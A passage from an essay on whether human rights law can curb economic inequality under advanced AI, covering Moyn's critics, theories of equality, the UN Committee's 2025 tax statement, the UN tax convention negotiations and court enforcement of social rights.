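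Experts had already made similar proposals inside the UN, with little result. In 1992 a special rapporteur, Danilo Türk, called for drastic measures against unjust incomes and named taxation as a central tool. Another, José Bengoa, concluded in the 1990s that intolerable degrees of income inequality violate people's rights. He also recommended a forum where governments, companies and campaigners could discuss social rights, and the UN set one up in 2002. Alston found that the UN had done little to follow up any of these studies, and that most treaty bodies were reluctant to develop ideas of distributive equality.

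### What human rights campaigners chose

The welfare states of the mid-twentieth century guaranteed a minimum standard of living and also narrowed the gap between rich and poor through taxes, competition law and state ownership. In Moyn's account, the Universal Declaration was a modest template for these welfare states. In the 1970s poorer countries proposed a New International Economic Order, a set of reforms meant to reduce inequality between countries, but richer countries did not adopt it. Free-market governments then began to cut welfare at home.

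Moyn (2018) argues in *Human Rights Are Not Enough* that during these years, organizations such as Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch set aside the economic rights in the Declaration and concentrated on shaming governments that abused their citizens. When campaigners took up social rights after the Cold War, they mainly tried to save the worst-off from destitution. Moyn does not think anyone had to choose between rights and equality. He gives the example of Zdena Tominová, a Czechoslovak dissident who had been beaten for her human rights work. In a 1981 lecture in Dublin, she surprised her audience by also defending the socialist ideal of material equality.

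Moyn's critics largely agree with him about the biggest organizations. Alston wrote that leading human rights groups had a "deep reluctance" to work on resources and redistribution. Young writes that Amnesty and Human Rights Watch were indifferent to social rights until the early 2000s.

Some critics object that Moyn treats human rights organizations as if they were the whole movement. In *Capitalism, Inequality, and Human Rights*, O'Connell separates what he calls the human rights industry from militant campaigns such as Abahlali baseMjondolo, a South African shack dwellers' movement, and Via Campesina, an international peasants' movement. These campaigns use the language of rights to demand redistribution and sometimes revolution. They show that campaigners for equality can use human rights, but O'Connell accepts Moyn's criticism of the industry, which he says includes many international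 organizations. The UN bodies that apply human rights law are much closer to that industry than to the militant campaigns.

Young gives examples with clearer results. Campaigners for HIV treatment fought the patent rules that made medicines unaffordable, and in some cases brought prices down. Protests against private water companies reversed privatization in some places, including Bolivia, and helped persuade the UN General Assembly to declare a right to water in 2010. Both campaigns went beyond charity, because they took something from owners as well as giving something to the poor. But they won access to particular goods. A similar campaign over AI might force a company to offer its medical model cheaply in poor countries, but the company's founders would still own most of its shares.

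de Búrca (2018), in *Shaming Human Rights*, attacks the distinction between equal status and material equality. Moyn suggests that most people now accept equal status in principle, even where governments ignore it. De Búrca replies that some 77 countries had laws against consensual same-sex relationships, and that racial equality in the United States is far from settled. She also doubts that campaigners against racism or sexism see poverty as a separate problem. She quotes UN figures in which disabled people make up 20% of the world's poorest, and 98% of disabled children in developing countries do not attend school. A law that got these children into school would raise their status and their later incomes.

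This is a good reply to the suggestion that work on discrimination does not change the economy. Alston also thinks many countries would be less unequal today without discrimination. But work on discrimination narrows only the gap between groups.

*Ethics & International Affairs* published another hostile review, *Human Rights Under Attack* (2018), by the political scientist Micheline Ishay. She accuses Moyn of dismissing the movement's enormous achievements and the people who risked their lives for them. But Moyn does credit the movement with combating repression, and its successes against dictators do not show that it can reduce economic inequality. Ishay's criticism that he provides no strategy for reducing inequality is stronger.

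### Whether human rights helped free markets to spread

Ishay also says that, in Moyn's account, the movement ended up abetting neoliberalism, the free-market policies of this period. Moyn's own position is milder. In *Human rights and “neoliberalism”*, he says he planned to call one essay "Why Human Rights Are Not Neoliberal (But Haven't Helped Either)". In New Humanist, he rejects conspiratorial accounts in which human rights helped bring about free-market policies, and describes the movement as unambitious in theory and ineffectual in practice. Eric Posner, a law professor who reviewed the book for Lawfare, calls it a fringe view that human rights caused inequality to grow within countries.

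Some writers want Moyn to go further. *Powerless companions or fellow travellers?* examines the charge that human rights organizations assisted free-market policies instead of merely standing by. Much of the debate concerns Latin America, where Amnesty opposed the torture and disappearances that accompanied radical economic reforms but generally paid little attention to the reforms' economic effects. Tocqueville 21's *Human Rights and Global Inequality* introduces a set of reviews in which Stephen Hopgood argues that class interests tie the big organizations to the free-market economy, and that human rights advocates thrive under the conditions that produce inequality.

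The evidence for any causal link is thin. Moyn points out that writers used the term "socialism" much more often than "human rights" until about 1989, when the order reversed, but word counts cannot show that one idea pushed out the other. Inequality also rose steeply in China, where independent human rights groups had almost no influence. To establish even the weaker charge that human rights distracted people from a more effective politics of equality, Moyn would need examples of campaigners or donors who moved from equality to human rights.

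De Búrca argues that Moyn blames the wrong institution, because political leaders, parties and financial institutions chose not to redistribute. She adds that democracy failed to prevent extreme inequality just as human rights did, and asks whether he has lost faith in democracy too. This is a strong objection to shaming human rights activists in particular, but it is less reassuring for anyone who hopes that human rights institutions could limit inequality. Although elected governments narrowed the gap in the mid-twentieth century, nobody has yet pointed to a country where human rights institutions did the same.

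Moyn attributes that earlier success to governments' fear of organized workers at home and communism abroad, which led them to concede high taxes and generous welfare. In his account, the human rights movement's main tool, exposing and shaming governments, does not frighten anyone in the same way. O'Connell adds that fast growth after the war made these concessions affordable, and he regards the period as an exception in the history of capitalism. Advanced AI would probably bring back fast growth without restoring the fear, because a company whose software does the work has little reason to worry about a strike.

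Moyn wants human rights groups to keep exposing abuses while other movements take up equality, although he thinks a stronger focus on labour rights could make a significant difference. Alston cites US research that attributes between a fifth and a third of the growth in wage inequality among men to the decline of unions. Labour rights are already part of the law, and they can narrow the gap without setting a formal ceiling on it. But they too would lose much of their force if employers no longer needed workers.

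### Whether it is enough for everyone to have enough

Some philosophers see nothing wrong with the distribution of goods in Croesus's world. Harry Frankfurt argued in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987) that what matters morally is whether each person has enough. If everyone had enough, it would not matter in itself that some had more. He thought that people who compare themselves with the rich lose sight of what they need for their own lives.

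Frankfurt gives an example in which ten people each need five units of a resource to survive, but there are only forty units. If everyone got four, all ten would die, whereas unequal shares could save eight. Equality can therefore be a terrible policy when there isn't enough for everyone. The example is less useful for judging a society in which AI has produced far more than everyone needs, because everyone would then survive on an equal share.

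The philosopher Paula Casal's *Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough* (2007) splits Frankfurt's view into a positive part, that it is important for everyone to have enough, and a negative part, that inequality no longer matters once they do. Human rights law clearly adopts the positive part but not the negative one, because a treaty that does not mention the gap does not declare it acceptable. Moyn's legal claim therefore does not support a government that cites human rights as a reason to leave large fortunes alone.

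At the other extreme, Larry Temkin argued in *Inequality* (1993) that it is bad in itself for some people to be worse off than others through no fault of their own. The usual objection, called the levelling-down objection, is that on his view the world would become better in one respect if Croesus's fortune burned, because the gap would close, even though no one would be better off. Temkin accepts this, but replies that the world could still be worse overall. The Kirk Center's reviewer points out that we live far more comfortably than most people who have ever lived, yet hardly anyone thinks we should give up our comforts to be equal with the dead.

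A third group of philosophers is concerned with relations between people. Elizabeth Anderson, in *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), argued that the aim of equality is a society without oppression, in which nobody has to treat anyone else as a superior. Philip Pettit defines domination as being subject to someone else's power to interfere in your choices at will. A slave with a kind master is still dominated, because the master could stop being kind at any time. Domination describes Croesus's world well, and it explains what is wrong there whether or not unequal wealth is bad in itself.

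### Which objections remain if AI makes everyone comfortable

An objection to inequality is instrumental if it is based on some further harm, such as hunger or early death. The most familiar instrumental objection is that money does more good for the poor than for the rich. Economists often assume that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to a person's income, so $1,000 does about a hundred times as much good for someone on $10,000 a year as for someone on $1 million. If AI raised the poorest person's income from $10,000 to $1 million, the case for taxing billionaires to relieve her needs would be about a hundredth as strong, however rich the billionaires had become.

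| Objection to a wide gap | Why the gap matters | If everyone becomes comfortable |
|---|---|---|
| Unmet need | Money does more good for the poor | Weakens greatly |
| Health and schooling | Poor families cannot afford good care or teaching | Weakens, unless low rank itself does harm |
| Competition for scarce things | The rich outbid others for land and for places at top schools | Remains |
| Political capture | Money buys influence over laws | Remains |
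| Status | People treat the poor as inferiors | Remains |
| Domination | The rich can control other people's lives at will | Remains, unless laws or voters restrain the rich |
| The gap itself | Some people have less through no fault of their own | Remains |

Competition and political capture are also instrumental objections to inequality, but they remain even when everyone is comfortable, because they depend on what people have relative to others. Young makes this point about education and the vote, which lose some of their value when others have much more. Someone with a million-dollar income could not buy a house by the sea if thousands of billionaires wanted the same one.

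Objections to unequal status do not depend on anyone lacking basic necessities. Advanced AI could strengthen these objections, since many people now gain respect from their work and might have no other source of it in a society divided between owners and people who live on payments. This depends partly on culture, however, and people who lived on a national dividend might think no less of themselves than pensioners do today.

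Domination matters most for human rights institutions, because the law can reduce it without closing the gap. If one AI company paid every resident a generous monthly income and could stop the payments whenever it liked, people would have good reason to avoid criticizing it. If a constitution guaranteed the same income and the courts could make the government pay, people would have much less to fear, even if the company's owners were as rich as before. But the owners could still decide which industries to build, which towns to abandon and which newspapers to buy, unless an elected government was strong enough to overrule them.

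## The duty to fund rights and the taxing of large fortunes

If advanced AI moves most income to the owners of capital, governments will have to collect much of the money for a guaranteed minimum from those owners. The Covenant does not mention tax, so any duty to tax has to come from the phrase "the maximum of its available resources" in article 2(1).

### How a duty to spend implies a duty to tax

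The argument depends on the word "available", which the Committee reads to include money that a state could raise as well as money already in its budget. Otherwise, a government could shrink its duties by cutting taxes. It could abolish its tax on company profits, close clinics for lack of funds and still claim that it had used everything available.

Most of that money would have to come from taxes. In *Taxation and Human Rights*, Baker (2025) describes tax revenue as perhaps the most significant and stable source of money for fulfilling the Covenant, but notes that lawyers still debate what article 2(1) implies for a country's tax system.

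In practice, "maximum" means the government bears a burden of proof. If people lack something that money could provide, and the state could raise more without doing greater harm, it has to explain why it did not. Few people would take the word literally, since a state that spent every dollar it could raise on social rights would have nothing left for roads or an army.

### What the Committee asked of governments in 2025

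The main official account of these duties is the Committee's February 2025 statement, *Tax policy and the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights*. The Committee gives two legal reasons for taxing: states need money to fulfil rights, and the ban on discrimination in article 2(2) requires them to address "socioeconomic and gender inequalities" as well as unequal treatment in law.

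The second reason goes well beyond the wording of article 2(2), and is probably the closest the Committee has come to recognizing a legal duty to narrow vertical inequality. But the Committee gives it one sentence and cites only its own earlier comment on discrimination in support.

Governments may still design their own taxes, provided that they respect the Covenant. How much freedom this leaves them depends on the Committee's choice of verbs:

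| Measure | The Committee's wording | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Follow fair procedures when making tax policy | "must observe" | Duty |
| Prevent taxes from harming people's rights | "must not" | Duty |
| Avoid undermining other countries' revenue | "require" | Duty |
| Make banks and advisers guard against tax fraud | "must adopt" | Duty |
| Assess who bears the burden of each tax | "should" | Expected |
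| Fund public services through progressive taxes | "should" | Expected |
| Adopt a global minimum tax on multinationals' profits | "calls upon" | Recommended |
| Tax each multinational as a single firm | "explore the possibility" | Optional |
| Set up a public global register of assets | "encouraged" | Optional |
| Make the richest people pay a proportionate share | "could consider" | Optional |
| Join a global minimum income tax on the very rich | "could consider" | Optional |

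The statement uses its weakest wording for the measures that would take the most from large fortunes. To find that a government breached a duty in the statement by refusing to join a minimum tax on billionaires, the Committee would have to show that the refusal left people's rights unfunded, or that the poor were paying in the billionaires' place. The Committee does directly criticize one policy, keeping taxes on income and profits low without adequately addressing high income inequality.

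The Committee is more specific about assessments, saying that governments should study the ratio of tax to national output, the revenue from each main tax, the burden on different income groups, and the effects of exemptions. In the country of 100 workers, where AI raised output from 100 to 1,000, such a study would show tax revenue falling from 24% of output to 16.5%, and the richest owner paying 15% of her income in tax while a worker without capital paid 30%. The government would not have to change its tax rates in response, but the figures would give its opponents a strong argument.

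The duty towards other countries could matter most for AI. The Committee blames low company taxes, wasteful incentives and financial secrecy for a "race to the bottom" that deprives other states of money for schools and hospitals. Suppose an AI developer sells its services across Africa but records the profit in a subsidiary in a country that taxes it at 2%. On the Committee's interpretation, that country should assess the damage to African budgets and correct it if necessary.

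The Committee also notes that taxes can discourage harmful behaviour, as taxes on sugary drinks do. The same reasoning might support a tax on replacing workers with machines, to protect the right to work, but the Committee does not propose one or mention AI.

### What UN committees have recommended to particular countries

UN committees had been advising governments on tax for years before the statement. Human Rights Watch's *Database of UN Human Rights Treaty Bodies' Statements on Taxation* collects their comments on tax from concluding observations, the findings they publish after reviewing a state. Its 184 entries date from June 2007 to May 2025, concern 98 countries and come from seven committees. The Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights wrote 85 of them, and the committee on discrimination against women wrote 40.

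The most common theme is how taxes affect particular groups, such as women or disabled people. Human Rights Watch found this theme in 76 entries, redistribution or the reduction of economic inequality in 44, and progressive taxation in 36. In many of the 44, redistribution is the main purpose of the recommendation, not just a by-product of raising money.

In 2018, for example, the Committee suggested that Argentina might review its tax cuts for high-income sectors. In 2021 it recommended that Bolivia raise direct taxes to build a progressive system that would reduce inequality, and in 2022 it asked Italy to reconsider its taxes on company profits, consumption and inheritance. The Committee clearly regards the gap between rich and poor as part of its job, which counts against the idea that human rights institutions care only about minimum standards.

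But the recommendations are general. The committees usually ask for "sufficient" or "increased" resources and don't address the technical questions about how much revenue a state needs. The database also records only what the committees recommended, not whether governments did it. Since the committees cannot compel a state to act, the 184 entries are evidence that they are interested in tax, but not that they influence it.

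The database has no entries for the United States, where most of the leading AI developers are based, but it has four for Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters. In 2023 the Committee on the Rights of the Child told Ireland to ensure that its tax policies do not contribute to tax abuse by companies registered there but operating elsewhere. This would cover an AI developer that avoided tax in Kenya by recording its profits in Dublin.

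### A tax lawyer's objections

Baker, a tax barrister and visiting professor at Oxford, wants human rights law to guide tax policy but doubts that the Committee should write the guidance alone. He says few people knew it was drafting the 2025 statement, and as far as he could find out, even the UN's committee of tax experts did not. He sees the influence of campaign groups in the text, and notes that the Center for Economic and Social Rights, which had argued for such a statement for more than a year, welcomed it on the day it was adopted.

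This objection weakens the statement's authority but does not show that its contents are wrong. Campaigners often supply committees with evidence, and whether an argument is good does not depend on who suggested it. The secrecy is harder to defend, because the Committee tells governments in the same statement that tax policymaking should be transparent and participatory. Baker makes this point in a footnote, while admitting that it would be "a little bit churlish" to do so.

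Baker is more persuasive about value added tax (VAT), a tax on what people buy. The Committee wants states to rely less on it because poor families spend more of their income on everyday goods. He replies that VAT is easier to collect and harder to avoid than income tax, particularly in poor countries where many people work informally and keep no records. A government can also protect the poor by charging less on basic food and fuel and more on luxuries.

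Baker is probably right if a state mainly wants to pay for a floor. In the country of 100 workers, people would spend about 712 of the 1,000 they earned after AI, and a 10% tax on that spending would raise about 71. But the tax would take 10% of the income of a worker who saves nothing and only 5% of the income of the richest owner, who saves half of what her capital earns. It would fund public services while her fortune continued to grow.

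Baker also complains that the Committee prescribes one approach for every country. He cites serious doubts about whether the current designs for a global minimum tax on companies would benefit developing countries. He sees no reason why human rights require a public register of assets when tax authorities could hold the information in confidence. He expects much of the statement to be out of date within a few years. That could well happen if AI changes where profits come from, though the duty not to drain other states' revenue would remain relevant.

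Finally, he objects that the Committee lacks expertise in tax and therefore relies too much on interest groups. He thinks it would be wrong for the Committee to judge governments by contestable principles, and suggests that the UN's tax experts should help clarify what human rights require. Those experts are mostly government officials, so their advice would be more practical, but they might be less willing to challenge governments.

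### Why growth could weaken the duty

Suppose that before AI, the country of 100 workers spends 0.2 per person on a floor of health care, schooling and income support. The total is 20, or 20% of its output of 100. AI then raises output to 1,000, and the government doubles the floor. The floor now costs 40, or 4% of output.

The government could pay for all of it with a 4.4% tax on income from capital. The richest owner would still have about 345 a year, while a worker who owned nothing would have 1.4, including the floor. The owner's income would be almost 250 times the worker's, compared with at most 28 times before AI. If the floor fulfilled everyone's social rights, the government would have no reason under the "maximum available resources" standard to tax the owner more.

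The outcome depends on whether the floor rises as fast as output. If the floor's cost grows at a rate h each year and output grows at a rate g, then after t years

share of output needed = starting share × [(1 + h)/(1 + g)]^t

If output grows 10% a year and the cost of the floor grows 3%, the floor's share of output falls from 20% to about 5% in 20 years. Growth therefore makes a floor easier to afford, which weakens it as an argument for taxing the rich.

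The Covenant partly counters this. It requires progress towards full rights rather than a fixed package, and promises "the continuous improvement of living conditions". It also recognizes a right to the highest attainable standard of health, which becomes more demanding as medicine improves. If AI helped to discover a cure for dementia that cost as much as a house, the duty to provide it could absorb a lot of new wealth. And if the Committee tied the floor to average income, the floor would always cost 20% of output, or 200 after AI instead of 40.

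The growth also has to happen before it can weaken the duty. If output were only 120 and labour's share were still 10%, the government's existing taxes would raise just 19.8. If unemployment doubled the cost of the original floor to 40, the government would have to tax capital at about 34% to pay for it, before spending anything on other services. The Covenant would then give it a strong legal reason to tax the owners.

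The duty to fund rights is therefore most useful where AI displaces many workers without making the country much richer. A poor country that imports its AI could easily be in this position, but most of the owners it would need to tax would live abroad.

### The Roadmap and the extreme wealth line

Olivier De Schutter, who succeeded Alston as UN special rapporteur on extreme poverty in 2020, thinks governments have relied too heavily on growth. In his 2024 report to the Human Rights Council, *Eradicating poverty beyond growth*, he argued that the pursuit of growth often enriches people at the top and damages the environment, and that governments should aim instead to fulfil people's rights. His *Roadmap for Eradicating Poverty Beyond Growth* (2026) is about ending poverty without waiting for output to rise.

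Advanced AI would remove a common excuse for poverty, that the country must first become richer. De Schutter's argument would still apply, because a worker without shares could stay poor while output rose tenfold. But a programme to end poverty would raise the lowest incomes, and the example above shows that a rich enough country could do this cheaply without reducing the largest fortunes much.

An extreme wealth line is the counterpart of a poverty line. It marks the level of wealth above which a society regards a fortune as harmful, for instance because it can buy political power. A government could use the line only for statistics, publishing how many people are above it, or it could tax wealth above the line so heavily that the line becomes a ceiling. In *Limitarianism* (2024), the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns suggests that nobody in a country like the Netherlands should have more than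 €10 million.

The Committee's optional minimum tax on the very rich is milder. The economist Gabriel Zucman described one version in a 2024 report for Brazil, which then chaired the G20 group of large economies. Every billionaire would pay at least 2% of their wealth in tax each year. Zucman estimated that this would raise $200 billion to $250 billion a year from about 3,000 people. Countries would coordinate so that billionaires would save less tax by moving abroad.

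In the country of 100 workers after AI, the richest owner receives 360 from her capital. If it earns 5% a year, her fortune is 7,200. The proposals would take very different amounts from her:

| Measure | Amount per year | Share of her income from capital |
|---|---|---|
| Existing 15% tax on income from capital | 54 | 15% |
| Minimum tax worth 2% of her wealth | 144 | 40% |
| Progressive income tax with a top rate of 50% | about 180 | about 50% |
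| Wealth line at ten times the average fortune | 270 | 75% |

In the last row, the state takes all her shares above the line and receives the income from them. Her share of the country's capital would fall from 40% to 10%. The 2% tax would leave her with all her shares if she could pay it from income, and it would be less effective against a fast-growing fortune. If her capital earned 10% a year and she reinvested the rest after paying the tax, her wealth would still double every nine years.

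Any figure for the wealth line would be arbitrary, as critics often object, but so are poverty lines such as the World Bank's $3 a day, which governments still find useful. How the line changes over time matters more. If it stayed at €10 million while AI made everyone richer, it would eventually include people with no unusual power. If it rose with average wealth, it would allow ever larger fortunes, though not a growing share of total wealth.

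Such a tax would be difficult to enforce. Much of an AI founder's wealth may consist of shares in a private company, whose value is unknown until someone buys some. Founders could also leave the country or stop building their companies once their wealth reached the tax threshold. A government that took their shares would become a major owner of AI companies, replacing one concentration of power with another unless it distributed the shares widely. Some countries' constitutions would also restrict or prevent the tax.

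An extreme wealth line would raise less money over time if it worked, because fewer people would have fortunes above it. This is a serious objection if the purpose is to pay for public services, but not if it is to stop anyone from becoming powerful enough to control the government. The Covenant supports the first purpose much more clearly than the second. It allows a state to adopt such a line, but the Committee's 2025 statement does not require one.

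### The UN tax convention

A single government cannot easily tax a company or billionaire that can move abroad. Since 2025, governments have been negotiating a UN Framework Convention on International Tax Cooperation. It would be a general treaty with two more detailed protocols, one on taxing services sold across borders and the other on settling tax disputes.

According to Bajpai (2026), in *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained*, Nigeria led the African Group, a bloc of 54 states, in proposing the treaty in 2022. These states were dissatisfied with tax rules that had largely been written by the OECD, an organization of mainly rich countries. In 2021 more than 135 countries accepted an OECD plan to tax some profits of the largest multinationals in the countries where their customers are, and to tax multinationals' profits at 15% or more everywhere, but implementation then stalled.

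Bajpai cites an estimate that the world loses $480 billion a year to tax abuse, with $311 billion lost to multinationals that shift profits and $169 billion to rich people who hide money offshore. Lower-income countries lose $47 billion of this, which equals 49% of their public health budgets.

The convention could give human rights law a formal place in international tax. Article 2(c) of the July 2026 draft, reproduced in the Tax Justice Network's *Report of the Fifth Session of negotiations* (2026), includes alignment with "States' obligations under international human rights law" among its principles. The Center for Economic and Social Rights (2026) argues that this principle has a definite meaning, because the Committee has been explaining "maximum available resources" since 1990. If states accepted this argument, they would bring the duty to fund rights into tax negotiations, where finance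 ministries usually decide.

The principle would guide the interpretation of the other articles but would not itself impose any tax. At the August session in New York, Norway, Mexico and Italy wanted to move all the principles into the preamble, the introduction to a treaty, where they would carry less legal weight. India and the African Group opposed the move. Brazil wanted to add a commitment to human rights and progressive taxation to article 4, on sustainable development, but the African Group preferred to keep that article unchanged.

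### Which countries could tax AI profits

Under traditional rules, a country can tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has an office, factory or other physical presence there. An AI developer can sell to millions of people in a country without any of these. The United Nations' *Co-Lead's Draft Framework Convention Template* (2026), an early draft from January, would have given a country a right to tax a company if, for example, the company has its market or generates its revenue there.

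The July draft is weaker. Under Article 5, a fair division of taxing rights "shall reflect the real economic contribution" of each country, including places where companies have markets, users or data. Negotiators also removed a duty to renegotiate older tax treaties that conflict with the article. Elsewhere, the draft would require states to bring their treaties into line gradually and to negotiate in good faith when another state asks, according to *UN releases draft Framework Convention on International Tax Cooperation* (2026), by the accounting firm EY.

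The South Centre (2026), a research organization founded by developing countries, wants to delete the phrase "real economic contribution" from the draft. The phrase could greatly harm a country that only uses AI. Suppose engineers in California train a model, a data centre in Ireland runs it, and a hospital in Ghana pays for it. The United States could argue that nearly all the value came from the engineers, while Ghana could point to the hospital's payments and its patients' data. The South Centre also wants any one link to a country, such as the location of users, to be enough to give that country a right to tax, because the draft's wording might require all of the links.

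Article 6 deals with very rich individuals but does not define the term. States would cooperate against tax avoidance and evasion, share general information about the methods people use, and "explore coordinated approaches" to taxing the very rich effectively. Every delegate who spoke in August supported having such an article. India, Brazil, Mexico and the African Group complained that it had become too weak, and several of them wanted states to "adopt" coordinated approaches rather than explore them.

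In its current form, article 6 would probably raise little tax from AI fortunes. Sharing information helps states find hidden money, but AI founders' shares in their companies are not hidden. Many countries do not tax the rise in a share's value until the owner sells, so a founder can become a billionaire without owing tax on the gain. A minimum tax like Zucman's could reach that wealth, and states might one day add one in a protocol, but the July draft contains no rate or threshold.

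### Taxing AI services where the customers are

The protocol on cross-border services has the best chance of raising money from AI. It covers "automated digital services", which companies provide over a network with minimal human involvement, and lists cloud computing and search engines as examples. The African Group and Russia want to add AI services by name. The African Group would also change "minimal" human involvement to "no or minimal" so that the definition covers autonomous AI.

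The customer's country could tax such a service even if the seller had no presence there. *The UN tax convention draft protocol on cross border services*, from the International Centre for Tax and Development, explains that a country could have this right if end users are located there or generate data there. The seller's home country could also tax the income, so the protocol needs rules to prevent both from taxing it in full. The protocol would also cap the rate in the customer's country, but negotiators have not agreed on a figure.

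The biggest dispute is whether a tax should be gross, meaning a percentage of what customers pay, or net, meaning a percentage of profit. Suppose an AI developer sells $100 million of subscriptions a year in Kenya. A 5% gross tax would raise $5 million whatever its profit. A 30% net tax would raise nothing if the developer made a loss, $6 million if its profit margin were 20%, and $18 million if its margin were 60%.

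Gross taxation would therefore suit Kenya as long as AI developers spend most of their revenue on chips and research. If AI later produced enormous profits, Kenya would receive more from a net tax. The African Group favours gross taxation because tax offices with few staff can collect it from the customer's payment, without checking a foreign company's accounts. The US National Foreign Trade Council, a business group, objects that gross taxes and overlapping claims would substantially increase the risk of taxing the same income twice (NFTC, 2026).

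A possible compromise is to tax a share of the developer's worldwide profit. The Tax Justice Network's *submission to Workstream II on Taxation of Income from Cross-Border Services* (2026) recommends more work on formulas for calculating that share. If the developer earned $10 billion on worldwide sales of $50 billion, and Kenya accounted for 0.2% of sales, Kenya could tax $20 million of profit under a formula based on sales. The July draft lets companies choose a net tax on "a reasonable allocation" of their profits, but Switzerland and France called this unworkable, and Kenya warned that multinationals would exploit it.

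None of these methods would compensate every country that lost work to AI. Many call centres in the Philippines, for example, serve customers in the United States. If an American bank replaced them with American software, the payer, the users and their data would all be outside the Philippines. The Philippines would lose the wages but gain no right to tax the software, because the protocol bases taxing rights on where a service's customers are, not on where the workers it replaces are.

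### Who opposes what

When a UN committee approved the terms of the negotiations in August 2024, eight states voted against them: Australia, Canada, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Argentina joined the eight in voting against when the General Assembly adopted the terms that December. Most of these opponents have nevertheless taken part in the talks and tried to change the drafts. The main disagreements in August were:

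| Issue | Countries wanting stronger rules | Countries wanting weaker or more flexible rules |
|---|---|---|
| Links that let a country tax | India and Peru: any one link should be enough | Switzerland and Sweden: only where economic activity occurs and creates value |
| The very rich | African Group, Mexico: "adopt" coordinated approaches | Belgium, Germany, France and others: add a separate article on national sovereignty |
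| Tax on services | African Group: gross taxation is a practical necessity | United Kingdom, France, Italy, Japan and others: gross taxation could be excessive |
| Older tax treaties | African Group: the core of the protocol should not be optional | European states: each country should choose which of its treaties change |

There is some room for agreement. The United Kingdom accepted that there is a case for letting countries with many customers tax more of the profits of the largest and most profitable multinationals, which would include some AI companies. According to the International Institute for Sustainable Development's *Midpoint of the UN Tax Convention Negotiations* (2026), delegates also seemed to agree that the protocol should cover digital services taxes, which some countries already charge on the revenue of large technology companies. Another dispute is over whether investors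 should be able to challenge taxes before international arbitrators, which the African Group opposes.

Some people who want the convention to succeed are cautious about the drafts. In *How can the UN framework convention become a legitimate, inclusive and durable forum?*, tax scholars Hongler and Mosquera Valderrama advise delegates not to turn every political commitment into a legal obligation. A stronger treaty could raise more money from AI, but only in the countries still willing to join it.

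The United States is the convention's most determined opponent. Bajpai reports that it objects to the move away from consensus decisions and has said it intends to reject and oppose whatever the convention produces. Its opposition matters more for AI than for most industries because so many of the leading developers and their owners are American.

The convention would still have some use if the United States refused to join. A country without a US tax treaty could still tax payments to American companies under its own law, as some do now. But the draft protocol applies to residents of the states that join it, so it would not cover a developer's American parent company. It could cover an Irish subsidiary that sold the developer's services abroad, if Ireland joined. Countries that tax American technology companies also risk retaliation, since digital services taxes have already caused friction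 with the US government. And the convention could not make the United States tax its own billionaires more.

### Where the talks in Nairobi stand

The sixth negotiating session opened in Nairobi on 30 November 2026 and is due to end on 10 December. Delegates are working from a revised draft released on 16 November. The Center for Economic and Social Rights' *The UN Tax Convention heads to Nairobi* says the draft meets some of the states' demands but leaves several of the most important questions open.

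On the first day, the African Group asked to restore a definition of tax-related illicit financial flows, which the new draft omits. Pintus reports in *UN Tax Convention*, written for a human rights organization, that article 4 had not changed either, despite repeated calls to strengthen it. Without a definition, states could more easily evade a promise to fight illicit flows, because they disagree about whether the term includes legal tax avoidance. Companies that move AI patents to low-tax countries often stay within the law, so much of the tax revenue from AI may depend on this definition.

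By the end of the first week, delegates had discussed articles 8 to 11, on harmful tax practices, disputes, mutual assistance and the exchange of information. The African Group wanted states to "adopt" measures against harmful practices instead of exploring them, but Mexico, Switzerland, Spain and others opposed the change. Ireland, speaking for the 27 EU members, asked for optional protocols and for a convention that complements existing rules. The Tax Justice Network's *UN tax convention* (2025), a page of live updates, reported on 7 December that Ireland also wanted any duty to change existing commitments to apply only to states that expressly accept it.

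Fabricius (2026) wrote in September, in *Africa Fights for a Fair Share of Global Tax*, that the talks had not resolved fundamental differences, and the disagreements remain much the same. Three more sessions are due in 2027, and the negotiators aim to submit final texts to the General Assembly in September 2027. If they cannot reach consensus, a majority of states can approve the protocols, but each government will still decide whether to join. Even if the talks finish on time, no country is likely to collect tax on AI profits under the convention before 2028.

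## What courts have achieved by enforcing social rights

Unlike the UN committees, a national court can order a government to act. *Rights without Resources* (Chilton and Versteeg, 2017) found that by 2012, 81% of the world's constitutions included a right to education, 71% a right to health care, 63% a right to social security and 39% a right to housing. Such a right could help someone who loses her job to software more than a treaty could, but only if judges enforce it and officials obey their rulings.

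### How a case runs

A case starts with someone the law allows to sue. In Colombia, anyone can file a *tutela*, a short petition about a fundamental right, without a lawyer, and a judge must decide it within ten days. In India, campaign groups can sue on behalf of people who could not easily do so themselves.

The judges then apply a standard of review, the test for whether the government has broken the law. Most Brazilian judges ask only whether a patient needs the treatment. South African judges ask whether the government's policy is reasonable. German judges ask whether a benefit is obviously too low, and whether parliament calculated it properly.

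If the claimant wins, the court chooses an order:

| Type of order | What the court does | Example | Who gains directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual order | Makes the state give the claimant something | Medicines in Brazil | The claimant |
| Negative injunction | Blocks a cut or another change for the worse | Benefit cuts in Hungary in 1995 | People who already receive the benefit |
| Declaration | Finds a policy unlawful and lets the government fix it | Housing in South Africa | Depends on the government |
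| Deadline for a new law | Makes parliament replace the faulty rules | Subsistence benefits in Germany | Potentially everyone on the benefit |
| Structural injunction | Demands a plan and supervises it, often for years | Displaced people in Colombia | Everyone the plan covers |

Landau (2012) found in *The Reality of Social Rights Enforcement* that courts rely mainly on the first two types because these look most like ordinary judicial work. A judge who orders a hospital to treat one patient can soon check whether it did. But other patients with the same illness get nothing unless they sue too. An order to change the hospital's policy could help all of them, but it is much harder to draft and supervise, and it involves judges in budget decisions.

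Courts are weakest at securing compliance, since they have no money or police of their own. Chilton and Versteeg point out that a government may carry out only part of a ruling, and that courts can lose their powers if they keep obstructing a government, as happened in Hungary and Poland.

### South Africa's test of reasonableness

South Africa's 1996 constitution gives everyone a right of access to housing, health care, food, water and social security. As under the Covenant, the state must work towards these rights within its available resources.

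The Constitutional Court first set out its approach to housing in *Grootboom* (2000). Irene Grootboom and about 900 other people, more than half of them children, were living on and around a sports field near Cape Town after an eviction. The government had a large programme to build permanent houses but did nothing for people who had no shelter. According to the Dullah Omar Institute's *Government of the Republic of South Africa and Others v Grootboom*, the Court held that the state must have a reasonable housing programme with short-, medium- and long-term parts. It declared the existing programme inadequate but did not order the state to give anyone a house.

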